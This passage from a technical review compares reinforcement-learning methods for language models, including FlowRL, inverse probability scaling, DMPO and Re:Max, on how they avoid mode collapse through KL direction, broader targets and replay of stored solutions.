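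The two answers differ because of what the policy can represent. A fully flexible policy can learn to avoid the mistakes within each method, but a policy that can't tell in advance which attempts will fail can raise its accuracy only by dropping the less reliable method. A real language model is probably somewhere between the two, so it may end up using only one method even if the target preserves both. MARA's equal treatment of all correct responses wouldn't remove the incentive to drop the less reliable method, which would still produce more wrong responses.

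Huang and colleagues report that accuracy eventually dropped abruptly both in runs with a KL penalty and in runs with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, changes more than the target. Another language model suggests several strategies for each problem, and the policy generates a separate group of responses for each suggestion. An additional loss term keeps any one strategy from getting too far ahead. Mesh Learning improved accuracy by up to 13.4 points, but part of that gain could come from the new prompts, which make the policy sample strategies it might otherwise never try.

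### Other methods with broader targets

Several other methods aim for a broader target, but most of them change the direction of the KL or the training data as well.

| Method | Target among equally good answers | Loss that spreads probability | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | Equal for every response | Reverse KL (in its standard version) | Policy's own samples |
| FlowRL | Set by reward, so equal | Reverse KL | Policy's own samples |
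| Inverse probability scaling | Equal for every outcome | Forward KL, on average | Policy's own samples |
| DMPO | Equal within each sampled group | Squared error, which has no direction | Policy's own samples |
| Re:Max | Equal for every stored solution | Imitation, as in forward KL | Own samples and stored solutions |

FlowRL (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to changing only the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as building a target from the exponential of the reward, learning the normalizing constant, and still minimizing a reverse KL. If reverse KL were harmless once the target was broad, FlowRL should keep equally rewarded modes.

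In a test in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent moved through a grid with several equally good regions, four of them in the two-dimensional version. GRPO and FlowRL both put most of their probability on a single region, even with an entropy bonus. Because the regions were symmetric, FlowRL's optimum would cover them equally, so the failure must have come from training. This is a useful counterexample to MARA's success, but the developers of a competing method ran the test, and the paper reports exactly the same error for FlowRL and GRPO in two and four dimensions. Tuning FlowRL for this task might also have changed the outcome.

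The competing method, inverse probability scaling, recovered all four regions. Its error was about a ninth of the other two methods' error in two dimensions, but only 29% smaller in four. It divides each outcome's reward by how often the policy produces that outcome, and its target is proportional to the reward. Two answers with rewards of 0.9 and 1 would get 47% and 53% of the probability, whereas the reward-tilted target would give the first almost none at β = 0.001.

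The paper presents this as a correction to the expected-return objective, but it also reverses the KL. If p_i is the policy's probability of outcome i, the average update is

Σ p_i · ( r_i / p_i ) · ∇ ln p_i = Σ r_i · ∇ ln p_i

The probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is the update for imitating samples from a distribution proportional to the reward. Apart from a constant factor, it is the gradient step for forward KL to that distribution. The success of inverse probability scaling therefore can't show that a broader target is enough without a change of direction. (The method can also include the usual penalty KL(π‖π_ref), which then pulls the policy toward the reference.)

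In practice, inverse probability scaling estimates each answer's frequency from a group of sampled responses. If seven of eight correct responses give A and one gives B, each A gets a reward of 8/7 and the B gets 8. The average is 2, so the update makes A less likely and B more likely. If all eight give A, they get the same reward and the update does nothing, so the method can't bring back an answer that no longer appears in the samples. Unlike MARA, it also needs a way to decide when two responses count as the same outcome.

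Li and colleagues blame mode collapse on reverse KL and propose DMPO (distribution-matching policy optimization) as an approximation to forward KL. For each group of sampled responses, DMPO computes target shares from the exponential of the reward. It adds a term to the GRPO loss that compares those shares with the policy's shares. It bases the policy's shares on the average log-probability per token so that long responses are not at a disadvantage.

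But the term is a squared difference, chosen for numerical stability, and swapping the two distributions leaves it unchanged. DMPO therefore doesn't test forward KL against reverse KL. It also treats each response in the group separately, so if fifteen of sixteen correct responses use one method, that method's target share is fifteen sixteenths. A method missing from the group has a target share of zero.

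On a set of hard optimization problems, DMPO had a quality ratio of 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, the ratios were 43.1% and 38.4%. These gains are consistent with broader exploration, but the quality ratio measures how good the solutions are, not how many different solutions the policy can produce.

Re:Max, the method d'Aliberti and colleagues propose, also changes the training data. It stores one correct example of each solution the policy finds and keeps training on the stored examples with equal weight, so a solution found once is trained on as much as one found a thousand times. Adding this replay to two algorithms generally improved both pass@8 and diversity. Like the stored answers in DPH-RL, the stored examples give the policy a training signal for solutions it has stopped sampling.

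D'Aliberti and colleagues report that, averaged over the five domains, their equal-weight replay beat the eight methods they compared it with on both correctness and diversity. One of those methods replays solutions in proportion to how often they occur. That comparison is a better test of the target, since both versions train on stored solutions and differ mainly in the weights.
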